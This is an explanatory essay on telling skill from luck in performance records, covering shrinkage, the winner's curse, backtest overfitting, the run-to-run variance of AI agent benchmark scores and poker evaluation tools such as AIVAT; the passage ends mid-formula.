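Hiding an outcome also hides whatever it could reveal about facts missing from the record. Suppose an evaluator reads a brief note about a patient with chest pain and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that sending the patient home was a sound decision. Suppose also that 2 percent of patients collapse within a day of a sound discharge and 6 percent within a day of an unsound one. If the patient collapsed, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

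(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.06) = 0.44

If the patient did not collapse, the probability rises only to 0.71. An evaluator who never learns the result stays at 0.70 in both cases. Hiding the result discards almost no evidence for most patients, but substantial evidence for the few who collapse.

An evaluator can recover this evidence by scoring the decision twice, before and after learning the result, if the record omits something the doctor knew and the hospital has data on how often each result follows sound and unsound decisions. The hospital can also compare the two scores to detect an overreaction to the result. If the evaluator's estimate of the probability that the decision was sound falls from 70 to 20 percent after a collapse, the hospital can see that the fall is much larger than the data justify.

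When the record contains everything the doctor knew, the evaluator should keep the blind score after learning the outcome. Registered reports come close to this situation, because reviewers see the full research plan. The result could still expose a flaw that everyone overlooked, but the journal does not reconsider its decision to accept the study because of the result.

Evaluators who know the outcome may also know where to look. Suppose a post-mortem reveals that a patient had a torn aorta, and the hospital wants to know whether the doctor should have spotted it on the chest X-ray. The hospital can have a radiologist who knows nothing about the case read that X-ray among similar ones.

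## Separating skill from luck in a performance record

Often nobody wrote down the reasons for a decision, and an evaluator has only the decision-maker's past results. The evaluator then has to estimate how much of a good or bad record could be due to luck.

### Skill plus noise

The simplest model treats each result as a sum:

result = skill + noise

In this model, skill is the average result a person would reach over an unlimited number of attempts. Noise is the chance variation between attempts, and it averages zero. If one surgeon always receives sicker patients than another, that difference is not noise, and the surgeon will be rated as less skilled unless the evaluator adjusts for it first.

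When n results are independent, the noise variance of their average is the variance for a single result divided by n. Reliability, R, is the share of the variation in performance records that comes from lasting differences in skill:

R = variance of skill / (variance of skill + noise variance / n)

R depends on the group as well as on the length of the record. Fifty results are more useful for separating skill from luck among beginners, whose skill varies widely, than among professionals who are all nearly equally good.

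Shrinkage uses R to estimate a person's skill:

estimated skill = group average + R × (record − group average)

Suppose the evaluator keeps a fraction b of the record's distance from the group average. The expected squared error then includes (1 − b)² × the variance of skill, from discarding real skill, and b² × the noise variance / n, from retaining luck. R is the right fraction to keep because the sum of these terms is smallest when b equals R.

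Suppose traders make bets at even stakes, and their true win rates average 50 percent with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The variance of skill is then 0.03², or 0.0009. The variance due to luck in a single bet, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, is about 0.25.

| | Newcomer | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 13 wins in 20 bets (65%) | 280 wins in 500 bets (56%) |
| Reliability | 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.25/20) = 0.07 | 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.25/500) = 0.64 |
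| Estimated true win rate | 51.0% | 53.9% |

The newcomer has the better record but the lower estimated true win rate. If true win rates follow a bell curve, the veteran has about an 80 percent chance of being the better trader.

Nobody can observe the variance of skill directly, but there are two common ways to estimate it. One is to subtract the variance that luck alone would produce from the variance of the actual records. The other is to correlate the same people's records from two periods of equal length. If skill stays the same and luck in one period is independent of luck in the other, the correlation equals R, because only skill links the two periods.

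### How many results it takes

A player who wins 50 percent of the time at even stakes has no skill worth paying for, while one who wins 55 percent will make a lot of money. Over n independent trials, the standard error of a 50 percent player's win rate is 0.5/√n. By the usual 95 percent standard, a record counts as different from 50 percent if it is at least 1.96 standard errors away. For a record of 55 percent, this requires

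1.96 × 0.5/√n = 0.05, so n = 384

Even then, half of the players whose true success rate is 55 percent would fail the test, because chance would put their records below 55 percent. Detecting 80 percent of them takes about 780 trials. The number of trials a record needs to pass the test is proportional to the inverse square of the advantage, so a record of 51 percent would need about 9,600.

Passing the test does not prove skill either. Suppose 50 of 1,000 players have a 55 percent chance of winning each trial and the rest have a 50 percent chance. After 384 trials, about 25 of the skilled players will pass, but so will about 24 of the others. An evaluator who can see the chance events, such as the cards each player received, can correct for some of the luck and so needs fewer trials.

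These figures assume independent results. As with the language model trained to pick stocks, extra attempts reveal less when they share the same luck, for example when a trader bets on 384 companies that all gain if interest rates fall. When the noise in any two results has a correlation of ρ, the number of independent results that would be equally informative is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation (ρ) between each pair of bets is only 0.05, 384 bets provide about as much evidence of the trader's skill as 19 independent ones. Making more such bets can never raise that equivalent number above 1/ρ, or 20.

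### Batting averages

Baseball is convenient for testing shrinkage because a player's later record shows how accurate the estimate was. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) looked at 18 professional players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. They used only these records to predict each player's batting average (the share of attempts that produce a hit) for the rest of the season.

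The spread of the 18 records implied a reliability of 0.209, so each prediction was about a fifth as far from the group average as the player's raw record. Shrinking the records this way reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, on a scale that gives every record the same noise variance. The shrunken prediction was closer than the raw record for 15 of the 18 players. In 1972 the statistician John Tukey had said that such methods would reduce error by no more than ten percent in practice.

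Roberto Clemente was one of the three exceptions. He had hit .400, the shrunken prediction was .290, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season. Earlier seasons had already shown that he was an exceptional hitter, so the group's average was a poor starting point for him. Efron and Morris deliberately included him as a hard case. A variant that limits how far an estimate can move from the record predicted .334 for Clemente and reduced the total error slightly further. Efron and Morris (1977) later explained that a statistician who shrinks the averages can expect more accurate predictions whatever the players' true abilities. This applies to the players taken together, and shrinking can still make the prediction for an unusual player worse.

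The 1975 paper also covers records of different lengths, using rates of toxoplasmosis infection in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest rate was 29.3 percent above what its residents' ages predicted, but this figure was very noisy. Shrinkage cut it to 3.5 percent, and the city fell to twelfth place. The second-place city's figure was much more precise, so shrinkage cut it only from 21.4 to 19.2 percent, and the city moved to first place.

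### Mutual funds and investment advisers

With more than a thousand investment funds in a market, a few will have excellent records even if no manager has any skill. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) examined how many such records luck alone would produce. They studied actively managed US share funds from 1984 to 2006 and measured each fund's alpha, its average return above that of a comparable portfolio that required no stock picking. They then ran 10,000 simulations that preserved the properties of the funds' actual returns but set every fund's true alpha to zero.

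After fees, few funds seemed to have enough skill to cover their costs. Before fees, the records included more extreme successes and failures than the simulations did, which is evidence that some managers were better than others. The records fitted a bell curve of true alphas with an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. On that estimate, about 2.3 percent of managers add more than 2.5 points a year.

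Many earlier studies ranked funds by recent returns and checked whether the winners kept winning. Fama and French object that such rankings are largely noise. Suppose luck gives a fund's alpha a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in any one year. Given their estimate of the spread of skill, a five-year record then has a reliability of 0.24, and it takes 16 years to reach 0.5.

Other researchers think that methods like these miss real skill. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, conclude that the Fama–French method can fail to detect skill even when some funds earn large risk-adjusted returns. They also find that a rival method too often detects skill where none exists. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, tested a third method on simulated funds. The method classified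 65 percent of funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2 percent as having zero alpha. A manager whose record fails a statistical test may therefore still be skilled.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman looked for skill among wealth advisers by correlating their performance rankings from different years. In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, Kahneman (2011) recalled a firm that had invited him to speak. According to the CFA Institute, the firm gave him the investment results of 25 advisers over eight consecutive years, and each year's scores were the main factor in their bonuses. The average correlation between years was zero. Hsu (2011) quotes Kahneman as saying he told the directors that the firm was "rewarding luck as if it were skill."

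A correlation of zero means that the advisers did not differ detectably in skill, but they could all have been equally good. Twenty-five advisers are also too few to rule out small differences. A true correlation between years of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from zero in this sample, yet it would give an eight-year average a reliability of 0.30. But the firm paid bonuses on single years, whose reliability would be only 0.05, so the bonuses would still have rewarded luck almost entirely.

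### When the best performers are not the most skilled

If everyone's record is equally reliable, shrinking the estimates toward the average does not change their order, so the person with the best record still has the highest estimated skill. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, show that the top performer may not have the highest estimated skill when an extreme result suggests that luck played an unusually large part. The evaluator should then give that result less weight.

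For example, suppose fund managers' skill averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point a year. Half of them use a steady method, and luck adds noise to their records with a standard deviation of 1 point. The other half use a risky method, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to 5 points. The two groups are equally skilled on average, and the evaluator sees only the records.

| Record, in points a year | Probability that the manager used the steady method | Expected skill |
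|---|---|---|
| +1 | 74% | 0.38 |
| +2 | 59% | 0.62 |
| +3 | 31% | 0.55 |
| +5 | 1% | 0.22 |

A manager with a record of +5 almost certainly used the risky method, so the record is mostly luck. The evaluator should prefer a manager with a record of +2.

In this example, the paradox disappears if the evaluator knows which method each manager used, because a better record then indicates more skill among managers using the same method. The paradox also requires the amount of luck to differ enough between the methods. If luck affected both about equally, an extreme record would be little evidence of which method a manager used.

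In Denrell and Liu's main example, markets differ in how strongly success leads to further success. A popular song attracts more listeners because it is popular, so a small early advantage can grow into a huge one. They later explained in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* that the 2012 result holds only if the strength of this effect varies between markets and evaluators do not know how strong it is. The result therefore does not apply when everyone knows that the effect is strong.

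The later paper describes another way that better results can indicate lower quality. A mediocre film that opens in many cinemas may outsell a good film that opens in few, though an excellent film with a wide release will outsell both. Middling sales can then suggest that a film opened widely and still did not do well. Among action and adventure films, average audience ratings rose, fell and rose again as sales increased. Dramas, which open in fewer cinemas, did not show this dip.

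Luck can also mislead evaluators when it follows the same distribution for everyone, if extreme luck is common enough. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) models firms whose skill is either 1 or 0, with equal probability, and whose performance is skill plus luck. Each firm's luck lasts for its whole life, as it might for a shop that happened to open in a good location. If luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, 76 percent of firms that perform above 1 are skilled, as are 94 percent of those above 3. With one long-tailed distribution, in which extreme luck is far more common, 67 percent of firms above 1 are skilled, but only 53 percent of those above 10 are.

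In the model, the worst firms close in each period. If luck is long-tailed and each firm's luck lasts, the share of skilled firms among the survivors first rises and then falls back toward half. If firms draw new luck in every period, the share keeps rising even when luck is long-tailed, because each survivor has passed many separate tests. A long record therefore protects against mistaking luck for skill only if luck changes during it.

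Some evidence points to a similar pattern in earnings. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a study that compared Swedish men's scores on a military test of cognitive ability with their later earnings. Average ability rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year (roughly €60,000), then levelled off and dipped slightly at the very top. Luck that builds on itself would produce this pattern, but so would family connections or skills that the test did not measure. The levelling off is also a weaker finding than a clear decline would be.

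Denrell and Liu's result affects whom an organization should imitate. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) also argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment. Someone who predicts a sensation every year will eventually be right about one that careful forecasters missed. An evaluator should therefore score all of a forecaster's predictions, including the failures.

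### AI agents whose scores vary between runs

An AI agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured this variation by giving most of their agents each question 64 times. They calculated the intraclass correlation, which has the same form as R but compares tasks instead of people:

intraclass correlation = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance between runs of the same task)

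On the hardest questions in GAIA, a test of multi-step reasoning and tool use, GPT-4o with web search was right 6.6 percent of the time. Its intraclass correlation was 0.30, which means that about 70 percent of the variation in its single-run results came from differences between runs of the same question. GPT-5 with search was right 44.2 percent of the time and had a correlation of 0.63, which puts that share at about 37 percent.

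Mustahsan and colleagues advise developers replacing an agent to trust a gain in accuracy only if this correlation also rises. That rule is too strict, because the correlation also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on each of 1,000 tasks would have a correlation of zero, yet its overall score would vary by only about one percentage point between runs.

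Their advice on how to spend a testing budget is sounder. Repeated runs of one task all share its difficulty, just as the trader's bets are all exposed to the same change in interest rates. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, spending 400 runs on 100 tasks, four times each, gives a standard error 68 percent lower than spending them on 10 tasks, 40 times each. Repeating tasks is the better use of the budget only when there are no new tasks left.

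*AlphaEval* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks, ran its best-performing agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, three times. The average score was 70.35 in finance and investment, with a standard deviation of 1.87 between runs, and 83.35 in procurement and operations, with a standard deviation of 4.72. The paper reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 78.63 to 88.07 for procurement, but that range is only one standard deviation either side of the average. The standard calculation for three runs gives roughly 72 to 95, an interval about two and a half times as wide. The ranking of agents may therefore be less certain than the paper suggests.

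To shrink these scores, a developer would also need to know how much competing agents' true scores differ. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 5 points in each field, a single run would have a reliability of 0.88 in finance but only 0.53 in procurement. Averaging three runs would raise the procurement figure to 0.77. These figures are rough because three runs are too few to measure the noise well, and they apply only to repeating the same tasks. Reliability would be lower for predicting how well an agent will do on new tasks.

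## Why selecting the best past result overstates its merit

People usually study the best performance records, such as those of the top fund, the most profitable trading rule or the highest-ranked AI agent. Luck contributes to many of these results, so they overstate merit even when the measurements are fair. This overestimate is called the winner's curse.

Suppose two trading rules are both worthless, and a test independently gives each one a score of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each score is unbiased, because it averages zero, the rule's true worth. But the higher of the two scores is −1 only if both rules score −1, so it is +1 three times in four and averages +0.5. An investor who picks the rule with the higher score and trusts that score will overestimate the rule's worth by 0.5 on average.

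The same thing happens when the options differ in merit. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. If every estimate is unbiased, then

average estimate of w ≥ average estimate of b = true value of b ≥ average true value of w

The selected option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option. The best option's estimate is right on average, and no option is worth more. The selected option's estimate is therefore too high on average whenever noise can put another option ahead of the best one.

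Picking the option with the highest estimate is still the right choice if all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options. The mistake is to believe the estimate, for example when deciding how much to invest in that option.

### A hundred strategies with no merit

Suppose an investor tests 100 strategies that are all worth zero, and luck adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. The best score will average about 2.5. Any single strategy has only a 2.3 percent chance of scoring above 2, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 90 percent.

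Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the best of N such scores:

expected best ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below with probability p. For 100 strategies, the formula gives 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53, close to the exact figure of 2.51. The expected best score rises slowly with the number of strategies, to about 3.2 for 1,000.

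### Oil leases and the optimizer's curse

Three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described the problem in 1971. According to Kagel and Levin's *Winner's Curse*, the engineers claimed that oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on early offshore leases. AAPG Explorer's *Bidding science saved* credits their article with the first use of the term "winner's curse".

Suppose the oil under a tract is worth $100 million to any company. Ten companies make independent, unbiased estimates of its value, with a standard deviation of $20 million. The highest estimate will average about $131 million, so if each company bids its own estimate, the winner will overpay by about $31 million on average. A company's estimates can be right on average over all the tracts it bids for and still be too high for the ones it wins. A model in *On Competitive Bidding* supports the engineers'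 hypothesis and shows that it holds much more generally. Bidders therefore have to allow for the fact that winning is evidence of an overestimate, and that outbidding 20 rivals is stronger evidence than outbidding two.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes an overestimate that can occur without competing bidders. In decision analysis, one analyst estimates the value of many options and recommends the highest, so the analyst's own errors help determine which option is chosen. In an oil auction, the estimates come from different bidders valuing the same object.

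Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options, using estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The overestimate shrank as the true values moved further apart, because noise then had less influence on the choice. Their original figures were too low, and these are the corrected ones from Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to*, the earlier article:

| Gap between true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
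|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, the original article had put the overestimate at 0.22, less than half the correct figure.

Their Bayesian remedy is to combine each estimate, before choosing, with a prior that describes how good such options usually are. If the prior and the noise both follow bell curves, this gives the shrinkage formula from the previous section. Suppose the true values of 100 strategies average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Reliability is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2. The highest raw estimate will average about 2.8, which shrinks to 0.56, the winner's average true value. The correction works because a shrunken estimate is the average true value of all options with that raw estimate, and picking the highest one does not change that average.

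### Trying many rules on the same history

Investors often judge a trading rule by a backtest, a simulation of how it would have performed on past prices. A rule may have adjustable settings, such as the day of the month to buy on, and a computer can try millions of combinations. Backtest overfitting occurs when the search finds settings that fit chance price movements in one past period.

A common measure of performance is the Sharpe ratio. It is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats the safe asset by 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. If a strategy is worthless, its measured annual ratio over y years has a standard error of about 1/√y. Longer histories therefore reduce the winner's curse, while further attempts increase it. The formula of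 Bailey and colleagues implies these figures for independent, worthless rules:

| Rules tried | Average best Sharpe ratio over one year | Years of data that bring this average down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 |

"Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism" (Bailey et al., 2014) concludes that nobody with five years of data should try more than 45 independent variations. Even that limit is not safe, because the best of 45 worthless rules would still have a Sharpe ratio of 1 on average. In slides from a talk, Harvey (2015) showed a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, nearly three standard errors above zero, beside 200 random series with an average return of zero. The best of 200 such series would average about 2.7 standard errors above zero, so the strategy's record was barely better than the best result expected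 by chance.

In a simulation reported in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016), a computer searched for the best monthly trading rule on randomly generated prices and found one with a Sharpe ratio of 1.59. On new random prices, the same rule had a ratio of −0.18. Selection alone caused this fall. Real markets would add other reasons for a rule to disappoint, such as trading costs and changes in how prices behave.

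### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, propose a test of the whole search. It measures how often the rule that wins on one part of the data does worse than the median rule on the rest. The procedure is as follows:

1. Make a table with a column for every rule tried and a row for each period's profit or loss.
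2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
3. Choose half the blocks, and find the rule that performed best on them.
4. Rank that rule against all the others on the remaining blocks.
5. Repeat this for every way of choosing half the blocks. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the chosen rule ranks below the median on the remaining blocks. If selection were no better than picking a rule at random, the share would be about 50 percent.

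Bailey and colleagues tried 8,800 combinations of settings on 1,000 days of random prices. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. In a test that didn't account for the search, the chance that its true ratio was zero or negative was less than 1 percent, but the probability of overfitting was 55 percent. When they added a real effect, higher returns in the first five days of each month, and repeated the search, the best ratio was only slightly higher, at 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13 percent.

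In some of their other simulations, the probability came close to 100 percent for worthless rules, partly because they had adjusted every series so that its Sharpe ratio over the full period was exactly zero. A rule that did well in the first half therefore had to do badly in the second, whereas ordinary good luck in one period does not make bad results in the next more likely.

The method needs the full results of every rule tried, including the failures. Leaving some out, or adding rules that were bound to fail, makes overfitting look less likely than it is. The method also measures rank rather than profit. If all the rules are equally good, the winner will often fall below the median while still making money.

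### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, offer a correction that needs less information. It compares the winner's Sharpe ratio with the best one that luck alone would be expected to produce. The analyst first calculates this benchmark, SR₀, by multiplying the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all trials by the expected best of N standard scores. The deflated ratio is then

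Z[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]

where SR is the winner's ratio per period, T is the number of periods, and Z converts a score into a probability using the bell curve. Skewness measures whether returns lean toward large gains or large losses, and kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are.

Suppose the winner has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily returns that follow a bell curve, and the ratios of all the trials have a standard deviation of 0.45. If only one rule was tried, the benchmark is zero and the resulting probability is above 99.9 percent. If the winner was the best of ten independent trials, the benchmark rises to about 0.7 and the probability falls to 96 percent. With 100 trials, the benchmark is about 1.1 and the probability is 79 percent, which fails the usual 95 percent standard, but a researcher who tried 100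 rules would pass by reporting only ten.

These percentages are confidence levels, not the chance that the strategy will make money, which also depends on how common good strategies are. Trials are also hard to count, because 100 slight variations of one rule are not 100 independent attempts. According to the reference article *Deflated Sharpe ratio*, analysts can group related trials into clusters before counting them.

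### Choosing among AI systems

Developers often compare several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and keep the one with the best test score. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60 percent, and the developer tests each on a separate set of 200 tasks. The best will score about 66.5 percent on average, an overestimate of 6.5 points. If they all face the same tasks, some of the luck raises or lowers all their scores together and doesn't affect which one scores best. If half the variance is shared in this way, the overestimate falls to about 4.6 points. The same calculation applies to choosing the best of 20 prompts.

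A training seed is a number that fixes the random choices made during training. When a developer trains a model with several seeds, part of the best model's lead may be real, because a lucky run can produce a model that remains better than the others. But its score overstates what the training method usually achieves, so a developer who wants to compare two methods should average over all the seeds.

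A developer may also have a model write several plans and keep the one with the best result. If a computer can check exactly what the developer wants, such as whether a proof is valid, the winning plan is as good as it looks. But when the score depends on luck, the best score overstates the plan's merit. Suppose a model writes 16 equally good delivery plans, and a simulator tests each on one random day, with delivery times varying by a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The best plan will appear to save about 18 minutes. Testing each plan on 25 independent days reduces this apparent saving to about 3.5 minutes, but takes 25 times as much computing.

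#### Trading agents

Language-model trading agents are exposed to the winner's curse because their test periods are short. *Trading-R1* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), not to be confused with Trade-R1, describes a model trained on data about 14 stocks from January 2024 to May 2025. It reports better risk-adjusted returns than other language models achieved on six shares and exchange-traded funds. The 100,000 training samples include about 20 for each stock on each trading day, so they cover far fewer than 100,000 independent market events. Even a test as long as the training period would leave a standard error of about 0.84 in an annual Sharpe ratio. The best of ten agents with no skill would then have an average Sharpe ratio of about 1.3.

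In the final training stage, Xiao and colleagues had the model generate answers, kept those that correctly predicted the direction of the price, and trained on them. A model that guessed at random would be right about half the time, and its lucky guesses would be kept as successes. Some of the reasoning in the training examples may therefore have reached the right answer by luck, though this does not inflate the test results if the test data are separate.

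An agent may also do better on past prices than on new ones because of leaked knowledge. The earlier experiments with cut-off dates showed that a language model may use what it read in training about later events. Leakage can inflate the result even when only one agent was tested, so adjusting for the number of trials does not correct for it. Testing on an unused part of the past does not correct for it either if the model has read about that period. Different stocks from the same months do not provide an independent test, because most shares respond to the same market news.

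A developer can separate the effects of leakage and selection by following all the candidates past the date when the model's training data ends. Suppose 20 prompts for the same model have an average Sharpe ratio of 0.8 before that date, and the best has 1.9. Afterwards, the average is 0.2 and the earlier winner has 0.3. The winner's ratio has fallen by 1.6, while the average has fallen by 0.6. Leakage could explain the shared fall of 0.6, but so could a harder market, and a simple trading rule that uses no language model would help to tell which. The remaining 1.0 is the amount by which the winner's lead over the average shrank, which is what selection would produce.

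### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of data and measure it on another that played no part in the choice. This leaves less data for choosing well, and Bailey and colleagues add that small samples leave too little for either purpose. They also say that researchers usually know what happened in the period they set aside. If the test data really is new and the researcher uses it only once, the winner's score on it is unbiased however many rules competed. Bailey and colleagues' objection that this method ignores the number of trials is too strong in that case, but it becomes right once the researcher sees a poor result, changes the rule and tests again on the same data.

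Testing a strategy on future data avoids most of these problems. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented an investment strategy at a conference and said they would publish its results six months later. Nobody could have fitted the strategy to prices that did not yet exist. But an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4, so such a test can reveal a disastrous strategy but can hardly confirm a modestly successful one.

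Cross-fitting wastes less data because the analyst chooses a treatment using one part of the data and measures its value on the other, then swaps the parts and averages the results. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for the value of a selected treatment, finds that cross-fitting performs best when the treatments are similar. When they differ moderately, methods that repeatedly resample the data often have lower squared error.

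Shrinking the estimates before choosing uses all the data both to choose an option and to estimate its merit, and it can improve the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. But the analyst must also estimate how much the options truly differ, which a handful of options allows only roughly. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that a wrong prior leaves some of the bias in place.

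Counting and reporting all trials is easy if a computer logs each one from the start, but nearly impossible afterwards. A private log also omits what other people tried on the same public data. Counting trials does not help researchers choose a better strategy, and a stricter standard will reject some strategies that work. Researchers with a product to sell or a paper to publish have little reason to disclose how many trials they ran, and Bailey and colleagues note that published backtests almost never include the number. They suggest that investors and journal editors demand an estimate of the probability of overfitting before they accept a backtest.

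## Reducing variance when evaluating agents in games of chance

Evaluators usually deal with luck by collecting more results, and it can take thousands to reveal a small difference in skill. In card games, the evaluator knows the probability of every card, so they can estimate how much the cards helped or hurt a player and subtract that amount from the player's result. They then need fewer results.

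Suppose a poker player bets everything with one card still to come. The player wins 100 with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses 100, so the bet has an expected value of 60. If the player wins, the last card added 40 to that value. If the player loses, it took away 160. Subtracting the card's effect from the result leaves 60 in both cases, so a single hand is enough to measure the bet's expected value.

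### Correcting with an imperfect estimate

Earlier in a hand, the value of a card depends on how both players will go on to bet, so the evaluator has to estimate it. The correction is

corrected result = result + average estimate before the card − estimate after the card

Suppose the evaluator wrongly values the winning card at +80 and the losing card at −80. Before the card is dealt, the average estimate is 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 80 = 48. The corrected result is 100 + 48 − 80 = 68 after a win and −100 + 48 + 80 = 28 after a loss. The table compares this with other estimates.

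| Estimated value of winning and losing card | Score after a win | Score after a loss | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100 | −100 | 60 | 80 |
| Accurate: +100 and −100 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Imperfect: +80 and −80 | 68 | 28 | 60 | 16 |
| Backwards: −100 and +100 | 140 | −260 | 60 | 160 |

The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the imperfect estimate reduces the number of hands 25-fold and the backwards estimate quadruples it. The average score is still 60 in every row, because the correction averages zero whatever values the evaluator chooses.

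This holds only if the evaluator has the right probabilities. If the evaluator thought the chance of winning was 0.7, the imperfect estimate would produce scores of 52 and 12, which average 44. The evaluator must also choose the estimate before seeing the card. Someone who used the backwards estimate after wins and the accurate one after losses would report scores of 140 and 60, which average 124.

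A correction of this kind is a control variate, a quantity with a known average that the evaluator subtracts from a noisy score to reduce its variance. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the general formula:

corrected score = v − c × (w − average of w)

Here v is the result, w is something else the evaluator measures, and c is a constant. With the best choice of c, the fraction of the variance left is 1 minus the square of the correlation between v and w. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19 percent of the variance, but a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75 percent. Reinforcement learning uses a related method when it subtracts a baseline from each reward.

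### Playing the same cards twice

An evaluator can also cancel out some of the luck without estimating card values. In duplicate play, two poker programs play each deal twice and swap seats the second time, so each gets the good cards once. If one program loses 100 chips with the weaker cards and the other loses 150, the first finishes 50 ahead over the two hands, and that lead cannot come from having better cards.

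A person who played the same deal twice would remember the cards, so duplicate matches against humans use pairs of players. One plays a deal against the program, while a partner in another room plays the same deal from the other seat. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) reports that matches involving two poker programs, Claudico and Libratus, used this method, but calls the improvement modest. Duplicate play does not cancel the luck in the players' own random choices, and players who bet differently with the same cards can win or lose very different amounts.

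Luck can still have a large effect on the result of a long match. In 2015, the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is a forced bet at the start of each hand.) That margin is huge in poker, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

In computer simulations, a similar method is called common random numbers. Suppose a developer compares two delivery plans whose times each have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If the developer tests the plans on separate random days, the variance of the difference between their times is 100 + 100 = 200. If the developer tests both plans with the same simulated traffic and their times have a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 100 + 100 − 2 × 0.9 × 100 = 20, so the developer needs a tenth as many days for the same precision.

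Shared luck made the trader's record in the earlier example less informative, but it helps here because the developer subtracts one plan's time from the other's. The developer still has to test both plans on many days, since the plan that does better in one day's traffic may be worse in general.

### MIVAT and AIVAT

*Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009) introduced MIVAT, which applies the correction from the all-in example to every chance event in a game. MIVAT uses a value function, a formula that estimates how much a player can expect to win from each situation. An earlier technique needed an expert to write this formula, but MIVAT learns it from past games. According to Kim and Sandholm, MIVAT cut the standard deviation by up to 62 percent in two-player poker with fixed bet sizes, but by only about 23 percent in the no-limit game, where players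 can bet any amount they have.

MIVAT does not correct for the luck in players' own choices. Good poker players choose partly at random, because if they bet only with strong hands, their opponents would soon notice. A player who bluffs exactly as often as they should may still happen to bluff against a strong hand and lose.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017) introduced AIVAT, a method that corrects for these choices too, provided the evaluator knows the strategy of at least one player. Suppose a program with a certain hand bets 30 percent of the time and checks, or passes without betting, 70 percent of the time. The evaluator values the situation at 20 after a bet and 10 after a check, for a weighted average of 13. The correction is −7 after a bet and +3 after a check, which average zero with the same weights.

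AIVAT also averages over the hands the program could have held. Suppose the program is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, always bets the strong one and bets the weak one half the time. It bets, and the opponent calls (matches the bet). Given the bet, the probability of a strong hand is 2/3. The opponent could not see the program's cards, so would have called either way. If the strong hand wins 100 and the weak one loses 100, the evaluator records 2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 100, or about 33, whichever hand the program held.

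#### The estimator

AIVAT adds a correction for each chance event and each choice by the known player to a base value:

AIVAT estimate = base value + sum of (estimate before − estimate after)

The base value is the average over possible hands:

base value = Σ π(z) v(z) / Σ π(z)

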